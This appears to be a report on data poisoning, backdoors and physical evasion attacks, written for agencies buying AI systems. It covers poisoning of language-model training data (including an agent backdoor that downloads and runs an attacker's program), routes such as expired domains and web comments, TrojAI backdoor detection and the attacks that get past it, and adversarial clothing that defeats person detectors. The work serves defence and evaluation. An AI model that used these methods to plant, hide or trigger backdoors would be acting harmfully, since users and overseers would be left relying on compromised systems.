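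That result fits the account of triggers above, since extra clean text that never contains the trigger weakens the association only slightly. In a further experiment, the team trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German when a trigger appeared, then continued training it on clean text, and the backdoor slowly faded.

Press reports claimed more than the study showed. ExecutiveGov, a US news site, wrote that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in "an LLM of any size", and TechRadar's *How many malicious docs does it take to poison an LLM?* extended the finding to models "regardless of their size". Birchtree's *LLMs can be poisoned* quotes the headline of Anthropic's post, the likely source of these claims, and notes that the text below it is more cautious. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are far bigger. Anthropic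 writes that it is unclear whether the pattern holds at larger sizes or for more harmful behaviour. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and on 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string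 of characters. Before the agent training, poisoned models scored 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks and the clean one 58.3, so capability tests would not have revealed the poisoning.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time with about 500,000 documents for the rare string, but only 1.4 per cent of the time when Hu and colleagues reduced the number to 2,500. Each result came from a single training run. Planting a harmful action in a finished agent may therefore take far more documents than making a raw model produce gibberish, though a 1.4 per cent success rate could still matter if an agent meets the trigger thousands of times.

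Researchers also disagree about whether later training removes the poison. In Hu's experiments it mostly survived, especially in larger models. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the opposite for a backdoor planted at a later stage. Poisoning 2 per cent of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests, about 90 examples, gave the attack a success rate above 90 per cent, but clean training on human preferences then switched the backdoor off. A buyer therefore can't assume that a supplier's final training has removed the poison.

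### How poisoned data gets in

The cheapest way to poison training data is through the open web. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues described two methods, which *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) calls practical at low cost. The first targets image collections distributed as lists of web addresses. When a domain on the list expires, an attacker can buy it and put up a different picture, so anyone who later downloads the collection gets the replacement. The second targets the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers train on. A false edit made just before a copy is taken stays in that copy even if volunteers remove it from the site minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini's estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text this way, or about 0.27 per cent of one well-known training set.

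Web comments give attackers a broader route into training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a planted comment would reach a training set. Of 181,857 web pages, 3.4 per cent had comments. In simulations, 71.9 per cent of planted comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of those passed the language and quality filters. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13 per cent. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could manage. The estimate assumes that attackers can post on every page with comments, so moderators and login requirements would raise the number of pages needed. Text planted through online advertisements never appeared in the extracted text.

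The comments also had a less lasting influence than a backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model retained about 40 per cent of the bias and a 709-million-parameter model less than 15 per cent. Larger models lost more of it, the reverse of what Hu found. The difference may arise because honest text about Boeing and Airbus counteracts a planted opinion, whereas there is no honest text that contradicts a secret trigger.

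A labelling contractor has better access than any of these outsiders. *3S-Attack* (2025) includes firms that collect or label data among its possible attackers. Souly and colleagues note that adversaries could also infiltrate the contractors who write fine-tuning examples, though they add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less. When Souly's team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000. One worker might therefore be able to supply enough poisoned examples over time, even for a large dataset.

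### Cases outside the laboratory

Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and gives four examples. The clearest real attack was in 2016, when users quickly corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay by talking to it. But Tay learned from the public, and a border agency has no reason to let travellers retrain its camera systems. The second example, the manipulation of Wikipedia and the image collection LAION in 2023, is the kind of weakness Carlini and colleagues demonstrated in their research. In the third, a 2018 study, small changes to the data misdirected models that recommend doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

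The remaining case is the Pravda network, a real operation made up of pro-Russian websites whose articles some chatbots cite. These citations don't prove that the chatbots trained on the articles, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just found online.

None of the four cases involves a military or surveillance model that someone poisoned while it was in service. They support Hershkovitz's claim if it means that people can poison models and have practical ways to do it, but they don't show how often this happens to military or surveillance systems.

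Hershkovitz also advises organisations to assume that some poisoning will occur. That is sensible for a language model trained on the open web, but for a small set of radar images from a few known units, the money is probably better spent checking the people and computers that handled them.

### Provenance, hashes and screening

For training data, a provenance record should also name whoever collected and labelled each item. If a labeller later turns out to be dishonest, the agency can then find everything that person handled, remove it and retrain the model. Without the record, it may have to discard the whole dataset. ExecutiveGov reports that in 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its domestic and foreign partners advised organisations to verify provenance while collecting data and to run quality checks.

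A cryptographic hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file produces a different string. If the people who compile an image dataset publish a hash with each web address, developers who download the images can detect any that someone swapped after buying the domain. The check also rejects images that a website has compressed again, so developers lose some harmless images. Hashes can't detect poison that was present when they were computed, so a Wikipedia copy that already contained malicious edits would still match its hash. To guard against such edits, developers can skip recent changes or copy pages at times an attacker can't predict.

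An agency can check labels by sending a random sample to a second firm, or by mixing in pictures whose correct labels it already knows. Both methods catch false labels, but neither would have flagged the face photographs in the anti-spoofing experiment, because every label there was right.

Outlier screening checks the content instead. The software turns each item into a list of numbers, finds the centre of each class and discards the items farthest from it. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a variant that compares training data with verified examples, and it cites earlier research in which stronger attacks defeated this kind of screening. Ordinary screening assumes that poison is rare and looks unusual. In the anti-spoofing experiment, poisoned images could make up half of the data or more, so the centre of the "live" class would move towards them and clean photographs might look like outliers. A separate,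 verified set would help there, unless the attacker had also supplied it.

Language models pose the opposite problem. The 13-billion-parameter model's training text is equivalent to about 155 million documents of the length the attackers used. A filter that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them would discard 1.5 million clean documents while looking for 250 poisoned ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters need to catch nearly everything. That seems too strict, because an attack with 100 documents failed in the gibberish experiment, so removing 150 of the 250 would have been enough. But an attacker can plant more documents to compensate. If a filter catches a share *r* of the poison, the attacker must plant 250 / (1 − *r*) documents to get 250 past it, or 2,500 if it catches 90 per cent. Planting that many through web comments would mean trying nearly two million pages.

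Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish and repeated instructions but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims. Natural-sounding prose is also hard to filter. In Hu's experiments, documents that stated the backdoor rule in ordinary sentences had no telltale format, and they worked far better than imitation conversations (92.7 per cent against 3.2 per cent with the file-path trigger).

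### Training separate models and letting them vote

Screening depends on recognising poison. To limit the harm from poison that goes unrecognised, the developer can split the training data into, say, 50 parts that share no examples, train a separate model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote.

Suppose 34 models classify a radar image as a tank and 16 as a lorry. A poisoned example added to the training data goes into only one part, so it can affect only the model trained on that part. At worst, it changes one vote from "tank" to "lorry", so *k* poisoned examples can at worst change the result to 34 − *k* votes for "tank" and 16 + *k* for "lorry". Eight leave "tank" ahead by 26 to 24, and nine produce a tie at 25 each. The classification therefore withstands nine poisoned examples if ties go to "tank", or eight if they go to "lorry". This guarantee holds for any trigger and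 any attack strategy, because it doesn't depend on what the poisoned examples contain.

The developer has to assign examples to parts by a fixed rule based only on the example itself, such as its hash. Otherwise, adding one example could move others to different parts and affect many models. Even with this rule, editing an example may move it to another part, so one edit can affect two models. The developer must also train each model from scratch or start from a trusted model. If all 50 start from the same poisoned model, they can all inherit its backdoor and vote for the same wrong answer.

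Nine examples is not many, and a guarantee against 250 poisoned examples would need a lead of 500 votes. That requires at least 500 models, each trained on at most a five-hundredth of the data. Models trained on smaller shares are weaker, as RAND found even when it split the data only three ways. Weaker models also disagree more, which shrinks the lead. Total training time may stay about the same, but every model has to process each new image. This is feasible for a small radar classifier but not for a large language model.

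The method can give more protection if the developer divides the data by who supplied it. If all of a labelling firm's work goes into the same part, a dishonest firm can flip only one vote however many examples it poisons, and the 34 to 16 result withstands eight or nine dishonest firms. Each model is then trained only on what its own firms labelled, which may reduce accuracy. A border agency could ask for this in a contract, but only if its supplier uses enough separate firms to make a vote meaningful.

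## Checking a supplied model for backdoors

An agency that receives only a trained face-matching model can't check the training data for poisoning. It has to evaluate the weights themselves, and ordinary accuracy tests aren't enough to decide whether to trust them.

Much of the evidence on checking models for backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

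### TrojAI's blind tests

TrojAI assumed that an outside firm had trained the model. The buyer could read every weight but had not seen the training data and did not know whether a trigger existed or what it might look like. The programme excluded backdoors in the network's design, because a buyer can compare the design with the published one.

NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models and planted backdoors in about half. In each round, they published some of the models, labeled to show which had backdoors, so that research teams could build detectors. They withheld the rest because IARPA wanted an automatic tool, and researchers with access to those models could have studied the suspicious ones by hand. Teams submitted their detectors to NIST, which ran them on the withheld models using its own machines, disconnected from the internet. In most rounds, NIST also kept back another set of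 models to check whether a team had tuned its detector to the test through repeated submissions.

The first rounds used pictures of traffic signs with a coloured polygon as the trigger. Some triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one position or in one colour, and others tinted the whole picture like an Instagram filter. In an object-detection round, a patch on one zebra stopped the model from detecting it, though the model still detected the rest of the herd. The triggers for text models were words or phrases.

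The reinforcement-learning rounds used software agents trained with rewards. One crossed a grid safely until it saw lava squares in the shape of a cross, then walked into them. Another steered a simulated vehicle into an obstacle when bystanders flanked or followed it. The network-security rounds covered detectors for malicious PDF files, Android apps and botnet traffic.

NIST eventually scored detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

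### Statistical traces in the weights

Weight analysis looks for a backdoor without running the model. The simplest version in TrojAI examines the last layer of a classifier, which computes a score for each class *k*:

*sₖ* = Σⱼ *Wₖⱼ* *hⱼ*

Here *hⱼ* are the features that the earlier layers extract from the picture, and in most common designs they are never negative. A trigger that sends every picture to class *k* has to raise *sₖ* whatever else the picture shows. Training tends to do this by making the weights in row *k* more positive, so an analyst can add up each row and look for one total far above the others. A trigger that works on only one person's face may not produce such a total. The buyer may also be unable to run this check on a face matcher that outputs templates, because the supplier needs the last layer only for training and may leave it out.

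Most weight analysis is less specific. Software computes summary figures for each layer, such as the largest weight, the average, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. A second classifier then learns from labelled examples which figures tend to go with a backdoor. This can be very quick. One team's software checked a whole round of PDF malware detectors in about ten minutes, but it took 34 hours to check a round of object-detection models.

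Getting the labelled examples is the main obstacle for a buyer. The agency would need dozens or hundreds of models like the one it is buying, many of them deliberately backdoored, but it has only the supplied model. The agency is better off if the supplier adapted a public model, because it can download the original and subtract its weights from the supplied model's, leaving only the supplier's changes.

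Models trained from scratch are harder to compare. Their internal units are in an arbitrary order, so the five-hundredth weight in one model doesn't correspond to the five-hundredth in another. On a set of handwritten-digit classifiers, a method that compared weights position by position had a ROC-AUC of 0.54. Sorting each layer's weights by size before comparing them raised it to 0.87. But on one kind of image model that shared a public starting point, sorting lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80 because it removed useful information about position.

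Backdoors are also easier to hide in larger models, since many tiny changes can add up to a strong response. When researchers kept the data and the kind of trigger fixed, detection became less accurate as the models grew. Reese and colleagues advise caution about the cause, because a larger model also yields more summary figures, so the second classifier needs more training examples.

Even a correct result from weight analysis is awkward to act on, because it gives the agency a probability that the model has a backdoor but no trigger to show the supplier.

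### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion works backwards from the harm. The analyst picks a class *t* that an attacker might want and has a computer search for a small pattern that turns ordinary pictures into *t*. A common way to set up the search is to find the pattern *p* and the mask *m* that minimize

Σ *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*), *t*) + *λ*|*m*|

over a set of clean pictures *x*. The mask determines where the pattern covers the picture, |*m*| is its area and *λ* sets how heavily the search penalises a large patch. In a clean model, a pattern usually has to be large to push every picture into one class. A backdoored model contains a shortcut that a small pattern can activate. The analyst repeats the search for every class and looks for one with an unusually small pattern.

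The repetition makes the method slow. If a trigger may work on only one class of picture, the search has to cover every ordered pair of classes, which means 9,900 pairs for a model with 100 classes. Several existing scanners took an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model, while NIST allowed ten minutes. A team led from Purdue University cut the time to a few hundred seconds with ODSCAN, which tries many possibilities for a few steps each and continues only with the promising ones. At the port, every entry on a watch list of several thousand could be the target, and a trigger that made the wearer match nobody would need a separate search.

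The table gives the highest ROC-AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each method in five of the rounds.

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

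The earlier object-detection round used one dataset and two network designs. The later round mixed several datasets and designs, which is closer to a buyer's situation, and trigger inversion held up much better there. Neither method did well on botnet traffic. Reese and colleagues consider inversion arguably the more successful method overall, especially as models grew.

Trigger inversion assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. A filter that tints the whole picture breaks that assumption, and several triggers aimed at one class can disrupt the search for a trigger. An adaptive attacker can also train the model so that patterns close to the trigger no longer guide the search towards it. Researchers within TrojAI built an attack of this kind, GRASP, that got past gradient-based inversion without weakening the backdoor.

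Detectors of both kinds often failed outside the round they were built for. NIST tested detectors from three successive image rounds on models from the other rounds. Many that had done well on their own round did poorly on the others, although one team's later entries did better. One detector for reinforcement learning agents was an exception. It measured how much each part of the scene influenced the agent's choices. A clean agent reacted against lava, but a backdoored one didn't, even with no trigger in view. The detector scored 0.99 on the first lava game and 0.98 on a new version without retuning, probably because lava is equally dangerous in both. Face recognition has no obvious equivalent to lava that a detector could use this way.

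### Language models and weaker backdoors

BAIT, developed by a team at Purdue, checks a language model for backdoors by searching for the planted answer rather than the trigger phrase. Testing every possible trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 30,000 word fragments allows more than 10⁴⁴ sequences of ten. But if a model was trained to produce a fixed sentence when triggered, giving it the first fragment of that sentence after ordinary prompts tends to bring out the rest. BAIT tries every fragment in the vocabulary as a possible start and flags continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

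BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC in TrojAI's first language-model round. Across 125 models, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older techniques. Those models included three that the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface without access to the weights.

That round was easier than it sounds because the planted text was identical every time, so a model that had learned the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would complete the phrase when given only "mercury". The test set also had only 12 models. If six of them were clean and a detector wrongly flagged none, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

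NIST's team later built models that answered the user's question correctly and then advertised a fictional product in different words each time, so BAIT had no fixed sentence to complete. A trigger can also be a topic, such as computer science, rather than particular words. Reese and colleagues therefore call large language models a "security crisis" and consider the traditional methods obsolete for them, despite the perfect scores.

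Making a backdoor less reliable can make it harder to detect. Four detectors with a perfect ROC-AUC on the original language models varied widely on 12 models whose backdoors had a lower attack success rate, and the worst fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. With so few models, reversing the ranking of one pair of models shifts the score by about 0.03, so small differences between the detectors mean little, but a drop to 0.5 is hard to explain by chance. In a question-answering round, the median drop was under 0.05, so weakening a backdoor doesn't always hide it. Still, an attacker might accept a trigger that works two times in three if it gets the model past the detector.

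Newer work tries to recover the trigger itself. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) describes a search in which the analyst sets a maximum phrase length and the number of candidates to keep. Keeping more candidates makes the search more likely to succeed but requires more computation. If the real trigger is longer than the limit, the search may find only part of it, which can be enough to flag the model as suspect.

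A backdoor's trigger can be hard to find because ordinary words also push a model towards particular answers. *CSO-LLM* (2026) examines a model that classifies text as positive or negative and has a backdoor that makes it label anything containing "Tell me seriously" as positive. When phrases were ranked by how strongly they push the model towards "positive", an obvious test, the trigger came 1,892nd. Innocent words such as "beautifully" and "wunderbar" scored highly because they do signal a positive text. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* deals with this by penalising candidates that already have a strong association with the answer.

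*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to find a backdoor's trigger from the weights, without running the model or comparing it with known backdoored ones. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar fixed the rule before creating the triggers, which guards against tuning it to them. But the two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards. An attacker who knows the rule can also train the model to defeat it, and Khilar does not offer a repair. In eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer had the highest score overall, although it still ranked first at some individual place in the network.

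### "Natural" trojans

Clean models can have triggers too. If nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, the model may learn to associate grass with cows, and someone could exploit that like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural" trojans. These trojans caused many false alarms. So did ordinary errors, because a badly trained model that keeps confusing two classes looks much like a backdoored one. NIST tried to limit the problem by using only accurate models and making them more resistant to adversarial patches, but false alarms persisted.

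A tool called Ex-Ray tries to distinguish natural patterns from planted triggers. Suppose two men, Alex and Brian, differ only in their noses, and a scanner finds a pattern that makes the model misidentify Alex as Brian. Ex-Ray first identifies the internal features the model uses to distinguish them, by swapping features between their pictures until the model identifies each man as the other. It then checks which features the suspicious pattern changes. If they are largely the same, the pattern is just a crude picture of Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. A planted trigger, such as a yellow sticker, would change features unrelated to either face. Adding this check improved one existing scanner's accuracy by 17 to 41 per cent and another's by 25 per cent.

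Whether a trigger was planted or natural matters more for dealing with the supplier than for securing the cameras. A planted trigger suggests sabotage and casts doubt on everything else the firm has delivered, while a natural one suggests careless training. A smuggler can wear either kind to get past the camera, so the agency has a reason to refuse the model in both cases.

### What an alarm is worth

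About half of NIST's models had backdoors. Among models on sale, the share is presumably far smaller, and that changes what an alarm means. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 is bad, and a scanner catches 95 per cent of bad models and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. For every 1,000 models, it will flag on average 0.95 bad ones and 0.05 × 999 = 49.95 clean ones, or about 51 in all. The chance that a flagged model is bad is

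0.95 / (0.95 + 49.95) ≈ 0.019

or about 2 per cent. An agency that rejected every flagged model would throw away more than 50 sound ones for each bad one.

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends heavily on how likely a backdoor was before the scan. If the agency has reason to think that 1 in 20 models from a particular source has one, perhaps because a hostile service has recruited staff there, the same alarm means a 50 per cent chance that the model has a backdoor. So the agency needs to know something about the supplier before it can interpret a scan.

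If a second scanner with the same error rates also flagged the model, the 2 per cent would rise to about 27, provided the two scanners' errors were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a natural trojan that causes a false alarm in one scanner may well cause one in another. A reconstructed trigger is better evidence because staff can print it, hold it up to a test camera and see whether it works on faces that weren't used in the search.

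A clean result lowers the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, but only if the scanner catches 95 per cent of the backdoors this attacker would plant. TrojAI measured its detectors on backdoors that its own testers had made. Some of the detectors are public, so a capable attacker can run them on a model before delivering it and adjust the backdoor until the detectors miss it. If those adjustments cut the catch rate to 20 per cent, a clean result would lower the risk only to about 1 in 1,200.

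### Scans of public repositories

Researchers have also run TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories. According to Reese and colleagues, these experiments have revealed no coordinated attack on widely used AI systems. Most publicly known cases of tampering are academic demonstrations or fairly crude attempts. The malicious models found in repositories contained harmful code but no hidden triggers.

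This result is mildly reassuring for someone who downloads a popular model, but it provides little evidence about models built for one customer, because a face matcher or targeting system sold privately to a government never appears in a public repository. The scans could also have missed backdoors triggered by a topic or a filter over the whole picture, backdoors that work only some of the time, and backdoors in networks whose designs differ from those the detectors were trained on. Even if a scanner flagged a model sabotaged for one buyer, it would not look like a coordinated attack, and someone would have to work out whether it was one of the many false alarms. Reese and colleagues warn against taking the result as a guarantee of safety.

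### Why removal remains unsolved

Discarding an expensive model on a 2 per cent suspicion is wasteful, so TrojAI later turned to cleaning models. An owner could in principle treat every model this way without first deciding whether it had a backdoor. NIST scored the attempts by fidelity:

fidelity = (*A*₀ − *A*₁)/*A*₀ × *C*₁/*C*₀

*A*₀ and *A*₁ are the attack success rates before and after treatment, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs. A perfect treatment scores 1.

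Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, did badly on traffic-sign models. The attack still succeeded 24 per cent of the time, and the accuracy of models that had never had a backdoor fell to 51 per cent. A more complex method leaves the weights alone and corrects the signals inside the model while it runs. It reduced attack success to 7 per cent and kept clean models at 98 per cent accuracy. However, it learned its corrections from 288 traffic-sign models, half of them with known backdoors, and an agency with one face-matching model has no comparable set to learn from.

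Language models proved much harder. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the entry with the best fidelity, 0.52, still let attacks succeed 66 per cent of the time. Another entry cut that to about 41 per cent, but the treated models then scored only 25 per cent on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, which is no better than guessing.

Some methods try to remove a backdoor by making the model forget it. Selective amnesia retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels, which erases both the backdoor and the model's ability to do its normal task, and then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled pictures. Its developers report better results than earlier defences. But backdoors can survive later training. NIST could measure what remained because it had planted the triggers. An agency that doesn't know the trigger can measure how much accuracy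 the model lost, but it can't measure how much of the risk is gone, so it can't be certain that a treated model is clean.

### Catching the trigger at the camera

The agency has another chance to stop a backdoor when someone presents the trigger. STRIP, an early method for detecting triggers at this stage, blends each incoming picture with several others and checks whether the model's answers change. Blending weakens an ordinary picture's influence, so the answers vary, but a trigger tends to keep forcing the same answer.

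Wahida, Chamikara and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, propose TrueBiometric, a system for face recognition meant to counter triggers that look natural, such as make-up, hats or glasses, when the attacker has kept the training labels correct. Five vision-language models, which interpret pictures and text together, vote on whether each face contains a possible trigger. If most of them flag one, the software adds a small amount of computed noise to cancel its effect, then passes the face to the matcher. The same process can clean pictures before training, and the defender doesn't need to know the trigger or have a set of verified clean pictures.

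Wahida and colleagues claim that TrueBiometric detects and corrects poisoned images with 100 per cent accuracy on three public datasets, without reducing the matcher's accuracy on clean images. These benchmark results don't show how well it would work against an adaptive attacker, who could test different make-up on similar vision-language models until most of them failed to flag it.

The design also suits logins better than border screening. If travellers arrived at the rate the Manchester cameras scanned faces, more than two a second, five models would together have to make nearly 12 judgements a second. Many of those travellers would be wearing glasses or make-up for ordinary reasons. Wahida and colleagues say the correction lets legitimate users through even when the vote flags them by mistake. On a watch list, the vote could mistakenly flag a wanted man's ordinary glasses, and the correction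 could then add noise that pushes his score below 0.64. An agency considering the system would need to test it on known watch-list faces, with and without glasses, and count how many true matches are lost.

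## Testing cameras and sensors against physical deception

Someone can fool a face matcher at the camera even if its training data is clean and it has no backdoor. This attack, called evasion, needs no accomplice at the supplier and is the easiest for an agency to try itself, because staff can print a pattern, wear it and walk past the camera. The results depend heavily on the camera, the distance and the light, so a trial under the wrong conditions can make a system look much safer or much weaker than it is.

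### How a small change flips an answer

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the model's error. An attacker leaves the weights alone and alters the picture to increase it. In symbols, he looks for the change *δ* that maximizes

*L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*; *w*), *y*), with no pixel value changing by more than *ε*

Zhang and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which the attacker takes whatever model he has, computes how changing each pixel affects the model's error, and shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the error.

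Tiny changes to a picture can fool a model because there are so many of them. A colour picture of 416 × 416 pixels consists of 519,168 numbers. Suppose each runs from 0 to 1, and raising it by 1 would raise or lower the model's score by 0.001. If the attacker changes every number by 0.01 in the direction that lowers the score, the total drop is 519,168 × 0.001 × 0.01, or about 5.2. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the score by only 0.007, because most of the changes would cancel out. Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they often behave enough like this for the attack to work.

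A traveller trying to deceive the port's cameras controls only what he wears, so he can't adjust every pixel of the video. His attack therefore restricts the area of the change, but not how much the pixels within that area can change. The pattern can be as conspicuous as he likes, provided a printer can produce it and it fits on a shirt or a pair of glasses.

Hiding a person from a detector, which locates objects as well as naming them, is harder than changing the label that software gives an object. The University of Maryland's *Invisibility cloak* (2019) explains that a detector considers thousands of candidate boxes in each picture. If a pattern suppresses only the box that fits the wearer best, the software picks another that overlaps it, so the attacker has to lower the scores of all these boxes at once.

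### What the printer, the cloth and the camera do to a pattern

A printer can't reproduce every colour, cloth folds, and a distant camera blends neighbouring parts of a pattern into one pixel. Attackers can prepare for some of this by computing a pattern that works on average over many simulated views. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, did so for a shirt. In simplified form, they looked for the pattern *δ* that minimizes

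average of *s*(*T*(*x*, *δ*)) + *λg*(*δ*)

*x* is a video frame, and *T* places the pattern on the wearer's shirt with random changes in size, angle, light and folds. *s* is the detector's highest score for any "person" box. The last term, weighted by *λ*, penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. To make the simulation realistic, the team measured how colours came out on printed cloth and filmed people walking in a checkerboard shirt to see how the squares moved.

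The finished pattern hid its wearer in 74 per cent of frames when the researchers added it to video digitally, and in 57 per cent when someone wore the printed shirt. A printed shirt designed without the model of folding cloth hid its wearer in 37 per cent of frames. An earlier pattern, which another team had designed for a sheet of cardboard, did so in 18 per cent.

Unlike Xu's team, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) found in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that simulating crumpled fabric made their patterns less effective, which they attribute to the harder computation. The results may differ because Xu's team took its folds from film of a real shirt, whereas Wu's used random crumpling.

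Wu's team also investigated why the attack weakens in physical tests. They printed photographs of people, dressed these "paper dolls" in paper patches and photographed them. The dolls involved no cloth or large-format printing, yet they fooled the detector only slightly more often than full-size posters did. The researchers concluded that most of the loss comes from the camera's processing, pixelation and compression. An agency should therefore test with its own cameras and compression settings, since results from phone footage may differ.

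### Shirts and sweaters against person detectors

Xu's team filmed two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt, and ran the video through YOLOv2, a detector published in 2017. They also filmed the wearer in various poses, one to two metres from the camera, and in several crowded places.

| Condition | Frames in which YOLOv2 missed the wearer |
|---|---|
| Indoors | 64% |
| Outdoors | 47% |
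| People and places not used in the design | 59% |
| Running on the spot | 63% |
| Crouching | 53% |
| Sitting | 32% |
| Office with people moving about | 73% |
| Car park | 65% |
| Busy crossroads | 54% |

The shirt worked well up to about 4 metres away and 20 degrees off centre. Success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, where part of the pattern was out of view, and beyond 7 metres the camera couldn't capture the pattern clearly. These distances depend on the equipment. The researchers shrank each frame to 416 × 416 pixels, so a sharper camera and a detector that uses full-resolution frames might pick up the pattern from farther away, which would help the attacker. Testers should record how many pixels the pattern covers as well as the distance.

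The results also depend on the detector's threshold. Xu's team counted a person as found only if the score reached 0.7. With a lower threshold, the detector would miss the wearer less often but produce more false detections.

Patterns do much worse against a detector they weren't designed for. When Xu's team computed a pattern for one of two detectors and tried it digitally on the other, it succeeded in 10 to 13 per cent of frames. A pattern designed for both succeeded in 47 per cent of frames on one detector and 53 per cent on the other, compared with 61 and 74 per cent for patterns designed for each alone. Wu's sweatshirts hid their wearer from YOLOv2 in about half of the photographs, but didn't transfer well to other detectors.

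Some reported rates are higher. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100 per cent for a wearer who stands still and 77 per cent for one who moves. The second figure is more relevant to an arrivals hall, where travellers are walking. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses a repeating pattern that covers entire T-shirts, skirts and dresses, so that some of it faces the camera from any side. These garments fooled detectors from several directions, so a tester who uses only a chest patch would underestimate what clothing can do.

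Tom Goldstein, who worked on the Maryland sweater, wrote as tomgoldsteincs in a Reddit question-and-answer session that "nobody should rely on such a cloak". He called the sweater a proof of concept that fails against other types of detector, in some environments and when seen from the side. Siva Kumar and Anderson go further in a caption in *AI Security*, calling the sweater "generally ineffective" for avoiding surveillance in real-world settings.

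All these tests used detectors that are now several years old. Because the patterns transfer poorly between detectors, the percentages are a weak guide to how a current detector would perform, and an agency can't assume that a newer detector is safer. To find out, it has to compute a pattern against the detector it uses.

### Glasses, hats and make-up against face matching

Shirts with patterns designed to fool person detectors may have no effect on a face matcher. A traveller who wants to fool the port's cameras has to change the template that the software computes from his face.

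The printed spectacle frames date from 2016, and Wu and colleagues also mention a 2019 attack that used a sticker on a hat. These attacks matter now mainly because they showed that a small accessory could be enough to fool face recognition. Siva Kumar and Anderson describe a 2021 workshop called "Drag Vs AI", whose participants used exaggerated make-up to confuse a face recognition system, though they give no success rate.

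Attacks on faces may transfer better than attacks on person detectors. Goldstein says that LowKey, a system from his laboratory, alters photographs to defeat several face recognition models at once. He says the altered photographs also defeated Amazon's commercial service, which probably uses a very different model. LowKey changes digital files, so a traveller couldn't use it against a live camera. But it could matter if the agency took watch-list pictures from social media, because someone might have altered them before posting, a risk that custody photographs avoid.

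In a presentation attack, someone shows the camera a mask, a printed photograph, a screen or an altered face. The threat differs between the two uses of the port's software. At an unattended passport gate, a traveller may hold up another person's photograph to obtain a match. At a watch-list camera, he wants to avoid a match, and anti-spoofing software won't help much if he shows his own live face but wears glasses meant to prevent one.

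### From one frame to a walk past the camera

Xu's 57 per cent refers to single frames, but a camera records many frames of each person. If the software needs only one detection and misses are independent, the chance of being missed in ten frames is

0.57¹⁰ ≈ 0.0036

or about 0.4 per cent. On that calculation the shirt is almost useless.

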